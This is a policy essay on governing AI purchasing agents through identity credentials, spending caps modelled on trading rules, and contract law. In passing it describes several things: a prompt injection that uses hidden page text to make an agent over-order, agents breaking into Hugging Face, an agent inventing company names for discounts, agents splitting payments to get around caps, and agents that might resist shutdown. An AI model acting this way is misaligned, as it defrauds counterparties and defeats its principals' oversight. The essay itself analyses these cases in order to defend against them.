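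None of this requires the developer's help. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* would apply the same checks whether a vendor provides the AI system or the user runs it locally. The firm could download an open-weight model, run it in the workshop and give it a credential without asking its developer. An identity rule therefore does well at preserving the freedom to build models. But it cannot make a person who runs such a model at home obtain a credential; only counterparties can, by refusing to deal with agents that lack one.

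### Public register or private certificates

Companies are already building private schemes. *Provable Authority* mentions Visa's protocol for authenticating agents to merchants and Google's for recording a user's authorisation as a signed mandate. A private system can spread widely without government backing. Chan and colleagues cite HTTPS, which uses certificates to confirm that a browser has reached the genuine website. No central authority enforced HTTPS, but it became the norm because browser makers, search engines and other advocates pushed for it.

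Hadfield accepts that private registers may develop but argues that they can govern only their own members and the parties to a transaction. Suppose the purchasing agent sends so many requests to a small varnish maker's website that the site crashes. If the varnish maker never joined the scheme, it has no right to learn who sent the agent. Company law solved a similar problem long ago by requiring a company that does business in an American state to file an address and name someone to accept legal papers, so a claimant doesn't have to track down its shareholders. Hadfield wants the law to require public, lasting and traceable identification for agents as well.

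The proposal would also require counterparties to check that an agent's registration is valid, just as employers face penalties if they fail to check that a new employee may work in the country. Revoking the registration would then work as an off-switch, because the agent could no longer find anyone willing to trade with it. This is the scheme's most attractive feature for a regulator, but a mistaken revocation could cut off a firm's supplies overnight, so the law should provide for urgent appeals. Hadfield would also allow revocation when an agent's training does not meet legal requirements. Used this way, the register would enforce a rule about models, and developers would have to comply with it.

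A public register of every agent instance would be enormous, and most entries would be out of date within the hour. It makes more sense to register deployers and principals publicly and let private issuers certify individual agents. Issuers would have a duty to tell a court who is behind a certificate. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act also focuses on companies and would create a list of agent providers, CyberScoop reported.

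### Requiring agents to identify themselves

Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments. They think IDs are most warranted where AI systems can have a large effect on the world, such as by making financial transactions or contacting people. They would let a payment service slow down requests from agents without an ID, but not block those agents entirely.

Under a voluntary scheme, a service built only for agents can require an ID, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an ordinary website cannot easily do so, because people also visit it, as do conventional programs, which have no IDs. A visitor without an ID may therefore be a person, an old price-comparison script or an agent in disguise. If the website blocks agents that declare themselves or charges them more, deployers have a good reason to pass their agents off as people. Voluntary identification works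 only if the agent gets something in return, such as faster service or, as Chan and colleagues suggest, a way past the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

Making identification compulsory does not make disguised agents easier to detect. Under the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, for example, a website would still have to detect a crawler that hid its identity. Hadfield's duty on counterparties gives them a reason to look for disguised agents, but it would also be a heavy burden on a small supplier that cannot tell an agent from a customer. A drafter could limit the burden by requiring identification only for acts where the counterparty already checks who it is dealing with, such as opening a trade account or making a large payment.

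### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill on agents inside government and corporate networks, the Stop Rogue AI Act, is the most detailed American proposal on the subject. They introduced it on 9 September, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). They argue that most organisations have no reliable way to know how many unauthorised agents are running in their systems. Employees switch them on, vendors deploy them, and some arrive inside other software. The bill directs NIST to write standards and guidance that would help organisations to:

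- keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of every agent on their systems
- verify who built and who operates each agent, with better evidence than the vendor's word
- monitor agents in real time for data theft, hijacking and behaviour outside their approved limits
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access, actions and interactions at any time.

The standards would also cover tamper-proof logs and tests of agents' security and reliability, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. NIST would have a year from enactment to produce them. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would add the standards to existing government guidance.

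The bill's requirements would be optional for the furniture firm unless it sold desks to the government. The sponsors' account of the bill also mentions no requirement for an agent to identify itself to a supplier, so the bill would not help the supplier count accounts. The bill would mainly work through procurement, since a software company that sells to federal agencies may find it simpler to build one compliant product for all its customers.

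Verifying who built an agent requires the developer's participation. The firm can sign a statement about what its agent may do, but only the developer can vouch for the model's origin. A developer could do this by publishing a signed hash of each release, a light duty comparable to the disclosures that a16z accepts. But once someone modifies an open-weight model, the hash no longer matches, and the standard would have to specify whether that person is now the "builder".

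The bill's supporters include the security company Palo Alto Networks, the domain-name seller GoDaddy and Infoblox, which manages domain name systems for corporate networks. Infoblox praised the bill for promoting standards built on the domain name system. These companies know the problem well but would also profit from selling the solution. The bill's prospects are uncertain because, as Axios noted, AI bills have made little progress in this session of Congress.

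### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST had started on the subject before the bill appeared. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The candidates include OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, and SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running software. They ask the public basic questions, including whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to issue and revoke its keys.

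NIST discussed bad practices in its August post, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as "planned". A year would be a tight deadline for the standards that Gottheimer and Lawler want.

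Booth and colleagues confine the project at first to agents inside businesses and agencies, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it enters. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The first results should therefore help the furniture firm manage its own agent, but they won't yet help the supplier, which has never heard of the firm.

### How identification fails

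Identification fails most simply when an agent has no credential of its own. People often give an agent their password, so its login looks like the customer's. NIST says businesses may struggle to tell such an agent from a human, and expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easy one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a worse case, because an agent that is breaking in will not present a credential, and some agents may have no identifiable owner. An identity rule therefore mostly makes honest deployers accountable. If nearly all legitimate agents carried credentials, a missing one would be a useful warning sign, but that will take some time.

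A hijacked agent can also hold a valid credential. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a dishonest seller might put invisible text on a product page telling the purchasing agent to order 500 tins of varnish. The agent still has its key, so its signatures are valid, and the supplier has proof that the firm authorised the agent to buy varnish. The credential identifies the person who answers for the agent but doesn't show that this person wanted the order. Narrow permissions, such as the $2,000 cap, would limit the loss. But NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authority may gain more by exploiting a security flaw or using a forgotten credential. The log would then show the wrong person as responsible.

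Delegation to other agents creates a subtler problem. The purchasing agent might start a sub-agent for each supplier, or hire another company's agent to book freight. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of technical proposals, describes cryptographic credentials that prevent an agent from passing on permissions it doesn't have. A sub-agent could then receive only permissions that the firm gave the purchasing agent, and the sub-agent's own helper could receive only permissions that the sub-agent has.

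Sub-agents must not receive more permission than the agent that delegates to them, but this rule does not limit the total. An agent with permission to open one account at a supplier can pass that permission to ten sub-agents, which can then open one account each. To prevent this, every sub-agent's credential must carry the original principal's identifier, so that the supplier can count the accounts opened by all of them.

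Revocation is also harder when agents share helpers. If the furniture firm dismisses the freight agent, that agent may still be working for a rival. VERA, one scheme in the survey, therefore revokes individual links in the delegation graph and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another independent line of authority supports it.

Even when identification works, users lose anonymity. A person can browse a clinic's website without giving a name, but an agent that must identify its principal everywhere leaves a trail of everything its user looks at. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. Chan and colleagues suggest selective disclosure, under which a shop might see that an agent has a safety certificate while only a public authority could see the user's name. The issuer could also give the furniture firm a different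 code for each supplier. Each supplier could then count the firm's accounts, but suppliers could not combine their records by matching codes. The issuer could still link the codes to the firm, so a data breach or a broad government demand could undo the protection. For this reason, too, the law should require identification for opening accounts and paying but not for reading a web page.

### The number plate analogy

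Vehicle registration is a natural precedent for registering agents. Hadfield includes it in a list of registration regimes, and a software maker commenting on NIST's August post says agents should be licensed "precisely like automobiles". The comparison holds in some respects. A number plate identifies the car's registered keeper whoever was driving, just as a credential identifies the principal whatever the agent decided. A stolen car keeps its valid plates, much as a hijacked agent keeps its key. The credential is better in one respect, because nobody can copy an agent's private key just by watching the agent use it, as they could copy a plate they had seen.

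But a car is a single heavy object that lasts for years and cannot copy itself. Police officers can also easily spot a missing plate on a public road, whereas an agent without a credential looks like an ordinary customer using a browser. And a plate doesn't show whether the driver has the owner's permission, which is half of what a supplier wants to know about an agent. Hadfield's other precedent, the company register, fits better. A company has no physical body and may act through thousands of people, but a claimant can still use the register to find out where to send legal papers.

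## Limiting what agents may spend and trade

Once a bank can tell that five agents work for the same furniture firm, it can limit their combined spending. Stockbrokers already apply limits of this kind to software. Trading programs were sending orders to stock exchanges without a person approving each one well before language models could buy anything. The United States has had a binding rule on those orders since 2010, so there is a record of how regulating actions works in practice.

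### Limits on automated trading

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that give customers the same access (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires these brokers to have controls that reject certain orders before they reach the market. A broker sets a credit or capital limit for each customer and for itself, and must refuse any order that would push the total over the limit. It must also refuse orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they seem to duplicate earlier orders. Each broker, not the SEC, chooses the "appropriate" thresholds. The broker reviews its controls at least once a year,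 and its chief executive certifies annually that the controls comply.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund cannot set its own limits. A narrow exception lets customers that are themselves registered brokers take over some of the legal checks if they know the ultimate client better. They may never take over the financial limits, and the first broker stays responsible.

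The EU's equivalent, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, is more detailed. Investment firms that trade by algorithm must block orders outside set price ranges, cap the value and volume of each order, and limit how many messages they send to an exchange. They also need a throttle that switches the system off after a trading strategy has run a set number of times and keeps it off until a designated employee turns it back on. This throttle is similar to the step limit that Osogami proposed for AI agents, but it is easier to apply because one run of a trading strategy is much more clearly defined than one "action" by a general-purpose agent.

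Article 12 of RTS 6 also requires a "kill functionality", which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it is connected to. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, says a single decision should be enough to do this. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. A credential would supply the same information for an AI agent. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. It also does not stop a faulty program from sending new orders, so RTS 6 separately requires firms to be able to shut the algorithm down.

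The American rule applies to every order sent through a broker's access, whether a person or a program produced it. A spending limit can therefore apply equally to people and programs, unlike a rule that only agents must identify themselves. Neither law imposes duties on the software's developer. Under RTS 6, a firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for complying. But the firm must also test that the software "does not behave in an unintended manner", and a furniture firm could not do that for a large language model without a lot of help from the developer.

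### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how an error in Knight's order router cost the firm more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had counted the shares already bought or sold, so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest the old code.

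In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a flag that had once activated the old code. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag activated the old code on the eighth server, which kept sending small orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

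The average trade was for roughly 100 shares, so a cap on the size of each order would have let nearly all of them through. A limit on the total could have stopped them. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff watched them grow on a screen that did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and that lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. During the incident, technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too.

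Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC only had to show that the firm lacked reasonable controls, not that anyone at Knight intended the trades or knew they broke a rule. Action rules are supposed to have this advantage over laws that require proof of intent. But the rule had applied to Knight for about a year by the time of the trades, and the firm's compliance department had concluded that its controls were adequate. The department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

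### What makes the trading rules enforceable

The SEC knew whom to hold responsible because brokers must register with it and keep written descriptions of their controls. Orders can reach the exchange only through a broker, so regulators need to supervise only brokers, not every investor or programmer. Europe also requires controls at the exchange. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to limit the number of orders each member sends per second and to run their own checks before trades.

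Money also provides a common measure of harm. A broker can add the value of a mistaken order for bank shares to that of a mistaken order for oil shares and compare the total with a limit before either order takes effect. The broker doesn't need to know why the program placed the orders. Osogami's scheme has no common measure of harm, only a count of steps.

Brokers also have their own financial reasons to comply. Knight's losses were about 38 times its penalty, and a broker may have to cover trades that its customer cannot pay for.

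### Payment mandates for agents

A payment mandate is a credential that covers only payments. Google's scheme for signed mandates is one attempt to standardize them. The furniture firm's manager could sign a mandate that names the account the agent may use, the sellers it may pay, and the most it may spend per payment and per day. The bank or card network would check each payment request against these limits and its own running total of the agent's spending, then pay or refuse.

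The manager could instead sign a mandate for one exact basket that names the seller and final price. The agent then has no discretion over the payment, but the manager has to sign every order, which is the work the firm wanted to avoid.

A cap on each payment would stop the mistaken transfer of $200,000, and a daily cap would limit the damage from many small mistakes. A list of approved sellers protects against fraudsters who persuade an agent to pay them, including through hidden instructions on a web page. But it prevents the agent from finding a cheaper varnish maker that the firm has never heard of. The firm could compromise by allowing small payments to new sellers and requiring the manager's approval for larger ones.

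None of these limits works if the agent can change them. RTS 6 addresses this by allowing only the firm that provides market access to set or change its clients' limits. The furniture firm's manager knows what a normal order looks like, so the manager should choose the cap and the bank should enforce it. Raising the cap should require a login that the agent does not have, because an agent that uses the manager's banking password could raise its limit before paying.

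### Splitting a $5,000 order

Suppose the firm replaces its monthly limit with a cap of $500 per payment, and the agent tries to place a $5,000 order that nobody has approved. If the seller accepts instalments, the agent can make ten payments of $500. This can happen without any plan to evade the cap, because a program whose payment fails may try a smaller one.

A daily cap of $2,000 stops the agent after four payments. But if each of the firm's five agents has its own $2,000 cap, together they can spend $10,000 a day, and three of them can complete the $5,000 order in one day.

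| Limits in force | Most the firm's agents can spend in a day | Progress on the $5,000 order after one day |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per payment | No daily limit | Complete, in ten payments |
| $500 per payment and $2,000 a day; one agent | $2,000 | $2,000 paid, in four payments |
| The same limits for each of five agents | $10,000 | Complete, using three agents |
| $500 per payment and $2,000 a day for the whole firm | $2,000 | $2,000 paid, however many agents take part |

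The cap must therefore apply to the principal. The market access rule already applies its financial limits to each customer in aggregate, however many programs the customer runs. RTS 6 goes further by covering customers who pass their access on to others. The firm providing access must be able to tell these streams of orders apart, though it need not know who is behind each one. A bank could likewise count spending by all the furniture firm's sub-agents against one cap while keeping a separate total for each.

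Timing creates another gap. If five agents each request $2,000 at the same moment, and the bank updates its total only when a payment settles, it will compare all five requests with a total of zero and approve $10,000. The bank has to reserve the money as soon as it approves a request. RTS 6 similarly requires firms to count every order towards their limits immediately after sending it. Knight's position limits for its trading groups had the same gap because they didn't include outstanding orders.

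Even a cap on the whole firm only slows the agent down. It can pay $2,000 on the first day, $2,000 on the second and the last $1,000 on the third. The delay is useful only if someone hears about the refused fifth payment and looks into it. Each bank sees only the payments from its own accounts, so a firm with accounts at three banks could spend $6,000 a day under three separate caps. The firm can prevent this by giving its agents access to only one account. Preventing it by law for every firm would require banks to share running totals, and some central service would then hold a record of how much every business was spending.

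### When a person must approve

Financial regulators spent much of 2026 deciding how closely people should supervise agents. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its decisions are not binding. In June it published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft for comment with 12 practices that it described as a menu for financial institutions.

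The final guidance followed on 15 October and was stricter about agents. Under it, financial firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval and should supervise higher-risk uses more intensively, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" because agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. For example, an employee with a $500 limit usually understands that making ten $500 payments to the same seller would defeat the limit's purpose, but an agent may treat the limit as one more condition to satisfy while completing the order. This difference also weakens the comparison with employment that Ball used to decide when a user is responsible for an agent's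 actions.

Regulators had earlier been less keen on human approval. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB considered overall accountability more important. Requiring human approval is compatible with that view if approval is rarely needed. Suppose a bank's agents make 100,000 payments a day and a reviewer needs one minute for each. Checking them all would take more than 200 people working eight-hour days. If a trigger selects one payment in a thousand, one person can check the selected payments in under two hours. But agents could avoid a trigger based on the size of each payment by splitting large payments into smaller ones, so the trigger should also respond to the running total or to repeated payments to one seller. The throttle in RTS 6 also responds to repetition.

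Some people who responded to the June draft wanted more than supervision. Erik P, in *Response to Consultation*, objected that the draft's controls operated before or after an agent's action but not during it, even though the FSB accepted that people could not monitor agents' decisions in real time at scale. The response compares the checks it wants with those at cash machines. When someone withdraws $200 from another bank's machine, separate institutions verify identity, account standing and the relationship between the banks before any cash comes out, and the banks settle up later from the record. For agents, the response proposes software that refuses a wire transfer above a set threshold unless it has extra verification, such as a person's confirmation. Payments would also stop whenever the checking system was unavailable. That is sensible for a bank transfer, but it would also prevent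 the furniture workshop's agent from buying screws during an outage.

Ramasamy S, in *Response to Consultation*, asked the FSB to pay more attention to the points where one agent hands work to another. Knight's router failed at such a point. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the customers' orders were complete, but the information never reached the router. A payment agent that relies on a separate ordering agent for confirmation that an invoice has been paid could fail in the same way, and pay the invoice repeatedly until it reached the cap.

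The FSB's guidance is for financial firms, so it does not directly cover the furniture firm's purchasing agent. US law on the matter was still unsettled in June, when Senator Warner wrote to ask the Treasury Secretary whether the Treasury would examine how existing law divides liability between banks and customers when an agent's payment results from fraud or error (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Ahead of Hearing with Secretary Bessent, Warner Encourages Treasury to Better Understand*, 2026). Until the question of liability is answered, banks have less reason than brokers to police their customers' agents, because a broker may have to cover a customer's bad trades, while a bank that carries out a foolish payment within the customer's mandate usually loses nothing.

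### Where the comparison with trading fails

Unlike Knight, the furniture firm has no compliance department and no chief executive with time to certify its software every year, and most businesses that use agents are closer to the furniture firm. A law on agents could still suit them if it followed trading law, which places the duty on the brokers whom investors must go through instead of licensing every investor. It could require banks and card networks to offer caps for each principal and to refuse payments above them. Developers would have no new duties, and anyone could run an open-weight model under the same cap as a commercial one.

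A more serious problem is that much of the harm agents do isn't reflected in how much they spend. When the purchasing agent invented company names to claim a 20 per cent discount, it spent less money than an honest agent would have. Under a $2,000 cap, the fraud would let it buy goods with a list price of $2,500. A cap would also let an agent spend $40 on stolen passwords as easily as $40 on varnish. The agents that broke into Hugging Face might never have triggered a spending limit.

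Trading law has the same difficulty with market manipulation, where a series of modest orders can mislead other investors without breaching any limit. RTS 6 requires automated surveillance for manipulation, but alerts may arrive as late as the next trading day, after the harm is done. It also requires firms to block traders from products they have no permission to trade. So financial regulators, who have the best common measure available, still have to list forbidden acts and investigate after the event, and regulators who cap agents' spending would have to do the same.

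Caps also depend on payments passing through an institution that can refuse them. Warner points out in his letter that payment tools for agents are developing alongside stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, and that new payment systems built around agents are emerging. Someone who holds stablecoins in their own digital wallet can send them without asking a bank. The wallet's software may enforce a cap, but the owner can choose a wallet that has none. A regulator could still limit how many dollars the firm converts into stablecoins each day at a licensed exchange. That would work for the purchasing agent, which only spends, but not for an agent that also earns stablecoins by selling things, because its income would never pass through the exchange.

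The purchasing agent could get around a payment cap by buying on credit, because many suppliers give business customers 30 days to pay. If it ordered $50,000 of varnish, the bank would see nothing until the invoice fell due. Trading rules avoid this problem because they apply when a broker enters an order, even though in 2011 the money could change hands up to three business days later. A cap on purchases would likewise have to count orders as well as payments. But orders go to many separate suppliers, none of which sees the firm's total, and a supplier that has already delivered the varnish will expect the firm to pay even if the agent's mandate didn't allow the purchase.

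## Deciding which agreements made by agents are binding

If the furniture firm refuses to pay for varnish that its agent bought on credit, the supplier has to show that the two companies have a contract. Rules that American legislators made in 1999 largely favour the supplier on this point, even if nobody at the firm knew about the order.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model state law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 covers contracts formed by "electronic agents", meaning programs that a party uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under Maine's version, *Automated transaction*, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or saw the resulting terms. The definition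 covers both a simple stock-reordering script from the 1990s and the furniture firm's purchasing agent.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 applies the same principle to interstate and foreign commerce. *ESIGN & the UETA* (Whitaker, 2001) notes that E-SIGN's definition of an electronic agent differs from UETA's only in immaterial wording. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because software helped to form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Both acts leave most questions about mistakes and unfair terms to ordinary contract law.

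One of the two rules on errors in UETA's section 10 protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. If the firm's manager typed 1,000 instead of 100 on a website with no confirmation page, the firm might not be bound by the order. If the purchasing agent made the same mistake, this protection would not apply, because no individual erred. Zambia's *Electronic Communications and Transactions* (2009) act has a similar rule.

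The other rule could help the firm if it had agreed with the seller on a procedure for catching errors, such as a query about any unusually large order. If the firm followed the procedure but the seller skipped a query that would have revealed the mistake, the firm could avoid the effect of the error.

### What the drafters assumed about software

UETA's official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool that works within its preset programming, so whoever uses the tool is responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw software that could learn and change its own instructions, but they left courts to adapt the definition when it arrived. In a 2000 article, the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin wrote that computers of the time did not know "when you meant 100 even though you typed 1000". On this view, the machine only carries out the person's mistake. An AI agent, by contrast, may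 query a suspicious quantity, but it may also make the mistake itself, ordering 1,000 when the manager asked for 100.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in July 2024, expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, whose output can vary even when the input is the same (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 5 protects contracts that no person reviewed, much as section 14 of UETA does. Under Article 7, the parties can agree how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. If a software company ran the purchasing agent as a service, the furniture firm would normally still be the buyer.

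Under the guide, a business by default bears the risk of its own system's output. Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes an exception when the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. For example, a seller should probably suspect an order for 100,000 boxes of screws from a three-person workshop. The exception also covers interference by outsiders, so it could release a firm whose agent had obeyed hidden text on a product page, but only if the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong.

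Article 8 is optional partly because it departs from neutrality between technologies. According to the guide, UNCITRAL usually tries to apply the same contract law whether or not a machine is involved. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. A new Commonwealth model law on digital trade is meant to make enacting it easier, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

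### What agency law adds

Courts developed agency law for people who make contracts on behalf of others. An agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software never agrees to anything. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, therefore classes computer programs "at present" as instruments of the people who use them. Accordingly, *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents but does not apply its doctrines to them directly.

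Actual authority is what the principal has told the agent to do, as the agent reasonably understands it. Instructions always leave gaps. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, without specifying which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it. A human agent must infer what the principal reasonably wants, and sometimes ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, so that they ask more often.

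*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* describes apparent authority as a central concept of agency law. Under this doctrine, if the principal's own words or conduct lead a seller to reasonably believe that an agent has authority, the contract binds the principal despite any private instructions to the contrary. A human purchasing manager who orders 1,000 units after being told to order 100 has no actual authority to do so, but the firm must usually pay because it gave the manager that job. Under UETA, the result would be the same if software placed the order. The firm can discipline or sue the manager afterwards, but it cannot sue a program. Its only possible claim is against the program's supplier, whose terms of service may exclude it.

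Human agents also owe their principal loyalty. They may not secretly profit from a deal, help the opposing party, compete with the principal or misuse confidential information. Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. The companies that build them are a more immediate worry, since one company might supply both the buyer's negotiating agent and the seller's. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would impose a duty of loyalty by statute.

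The rules on delegation are harder to transfer to software. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the principal cannot be reached. The appointing agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. An AI agent cannot bear that responsibility, so if the purchasing agent starts a subagent to book freight, the law has to attribute the bookings to the firm or to another company.

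Principals usually control human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and Kolt argues that all of these may work less well on software:

- **Incentives.** A bonus works because people want money, whereas software pursues whatever objective it was built to pursue. Programming an agent to value its own money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also come from incompetence, and no bonus would have removed the extra zero.
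- **Monitoring.** Agents can act too fast, in too many places and too strangely for people to follow. Other AI systems can watch them but may share their flaws, and spotting a bad order does not by itself prevent it.
- **Enforcement.** Dismissal, fines and disgrace deter people. Shutting down an agent that runs an important process may be expensive, and the agent may resist. Fines and disgrace have no obvious effect on software.

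Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They argue that ordinary software engineering addresses several of these concerns, arguably with stronger controls than the law has over human agents. An ordering system that rejects any quantity above 200 works whether or not the agent fears punishment. This argument is persuasive for limits someone has thought to set. It also suggests that contract law can usefully make the people who could set such limits pay when they don't.

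### Four rules a drafter could choose

A rule about which agreements are binding doesn't need an inspector to enforce it, because a seller who wants to be paid has a reason to comply. The rule works the same way whether the buyer's agent runs on a commercial or an open-weight model. But different versions of the rule give buyers and sellers different reasons to be careful.

**The deployer is always bound.** The buyer bears the whole loss from its agent's mistakes. Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) comes close to this rule, because a party that uses an electronic agent is generally bound whether or not it reviewed the terms. The rule lets sellers ship at once without investigating the buyer, and it gives deployers a strong reason to set quantity limits. Some businesses accept the cost anyway. Desai and Riedl mention a company head who honoured wrong prices that AI software had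 quoted to customers, and kept testing the software to prevent more. Without exceptions, however, the rule would reward a seller who noticed an obvious mistake and kept quiet, or who designed a web page to cause one.

**A firm that deploys an agent is bound only by agreements within the limits it has published for that agent, for example in the agent's credential.** The firm pays for mistakes within those limits, and the seller bears the loss from accepting anything beyond them. Sellers will therefore check credentials, and may refuse agents that have none or whose limits are too vague. The seller's software must be able to read the limits. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a bank's payment agent and a corporate customer's treasury agent that settle a payment while the limits on their authority are in paper documents and separate systems that neither agent can read at the time.

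Sellers must also be able to check published limits. A seller can easily compare a cap of $2,000 per order with an invoice, but no single supplier sees the firm's total spending for the month. Drafters should therefore let a monthly cap make a contract non-binding only if the seller could look up the remaining balance.

**The deployer may cancel within a set time.** This moves the cost of shipping, handling and lost sales to the seller, unless the buyer has to reimburse it. Sellers would delay dispatch until the period ended, raise prices or charge a cancellation fee. Without a fee, agents could order the same goods from five suppliers and cancel four orders once the cheapest had confirmed. Limiting the right to genuine mistakes would prevent this in principle, but sellers would struggle to tell a mistake from a change of mind. The requirements in Section 10 of UETA to give prompt notice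 and return the goods are a useful model.

**Large contracts and certain types of contract would need human approval.** An agent could buy screws on its own, but a person would have to approve any order above a set value and any loan, lease or guarantee. If a required approval was missing, the seller would bear any loss from going ahead. The buyer would bear the loss if the contract was approved or didn't need approval. Sellers would ask for proof of approval on large orders, and some would invite buyers to split them, so the threshold should apply to the combined value of a buyer's orders from one seller over a week or a month. Loans, leases and guarantees would need approval at any value because value alone is a poor guide to risk. For example, a guarantee may cost nothing when the agent signs it and ruin the firm a year later.

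### Ordering 1,000 boxes instead of 100

Suppose the manager tells the purchasing agent to buy 100 boxes of screws at $4 each, but the agent orders 1,000. The seller is a wholesaler that ships orders of this size every day, so it has no reason to suspect a mistake, and it sends the boxes out that afternoon. The firm owes $4,000 instead of $400. It can resell the 900 surplus boxes for half price, at a loss of $1,800. If the firm returns them instead, the seller can sell them at full price but spends $300 on freight and handling.

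Under current American law the firm would almost certainly have to pay. UETA recognises the contract, and section 10 does not protect the firm from its own agent's error. Courts can release a party from a contract because of a one-sided mistake, but generally only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Article 8 of the UN model law would not help either, because the wholesaler neither knew nor should have known about the error.

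| Rule | Does the order bind the firm? | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer always bound | Yes | Firm, $1,800 |
| Published authority of $5,000 per order | Yes | Firm, $1,800 |
| Published authority of $2,000 per order | No | Seller, $300 |
| Right to cancel within 48 hours; firm notices after one day | Not once the firm cancels | Seller, $300, unless the firm must reimburse it |
| Right to cancel within 48 hours; firm notices on the third day | Yes | Firm, $1,800 |
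| Human assent above $2,500; nobody assented | No | Seller, $300 |
| Human assent above $10,000 | Yes | Firm, $1,800 |

Under present law, the wholesaler wins because it acted innocently. Under the rules on published authority or human assent, it would lose because it did not check a limit, even though the order looked normal. That is fair if the seller's software can check in a fraction of a second, but it is harsh on a small shop that has to check by hand.

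The size of the loss also depends on whether the firm returns the surplus boxes. Even if the order binds the firm, the two sides can negotiate a return. The firm would gain by paying anything less than $1,800, and the seller would gain by accepting anything more than $300. A right to cancel that made the firm pay the $300 would reach a similar result without negotiation. This right would work badly for timber cut to the firm's measurements, which the seller could not resell, so a drafter should exclude goods made to order.

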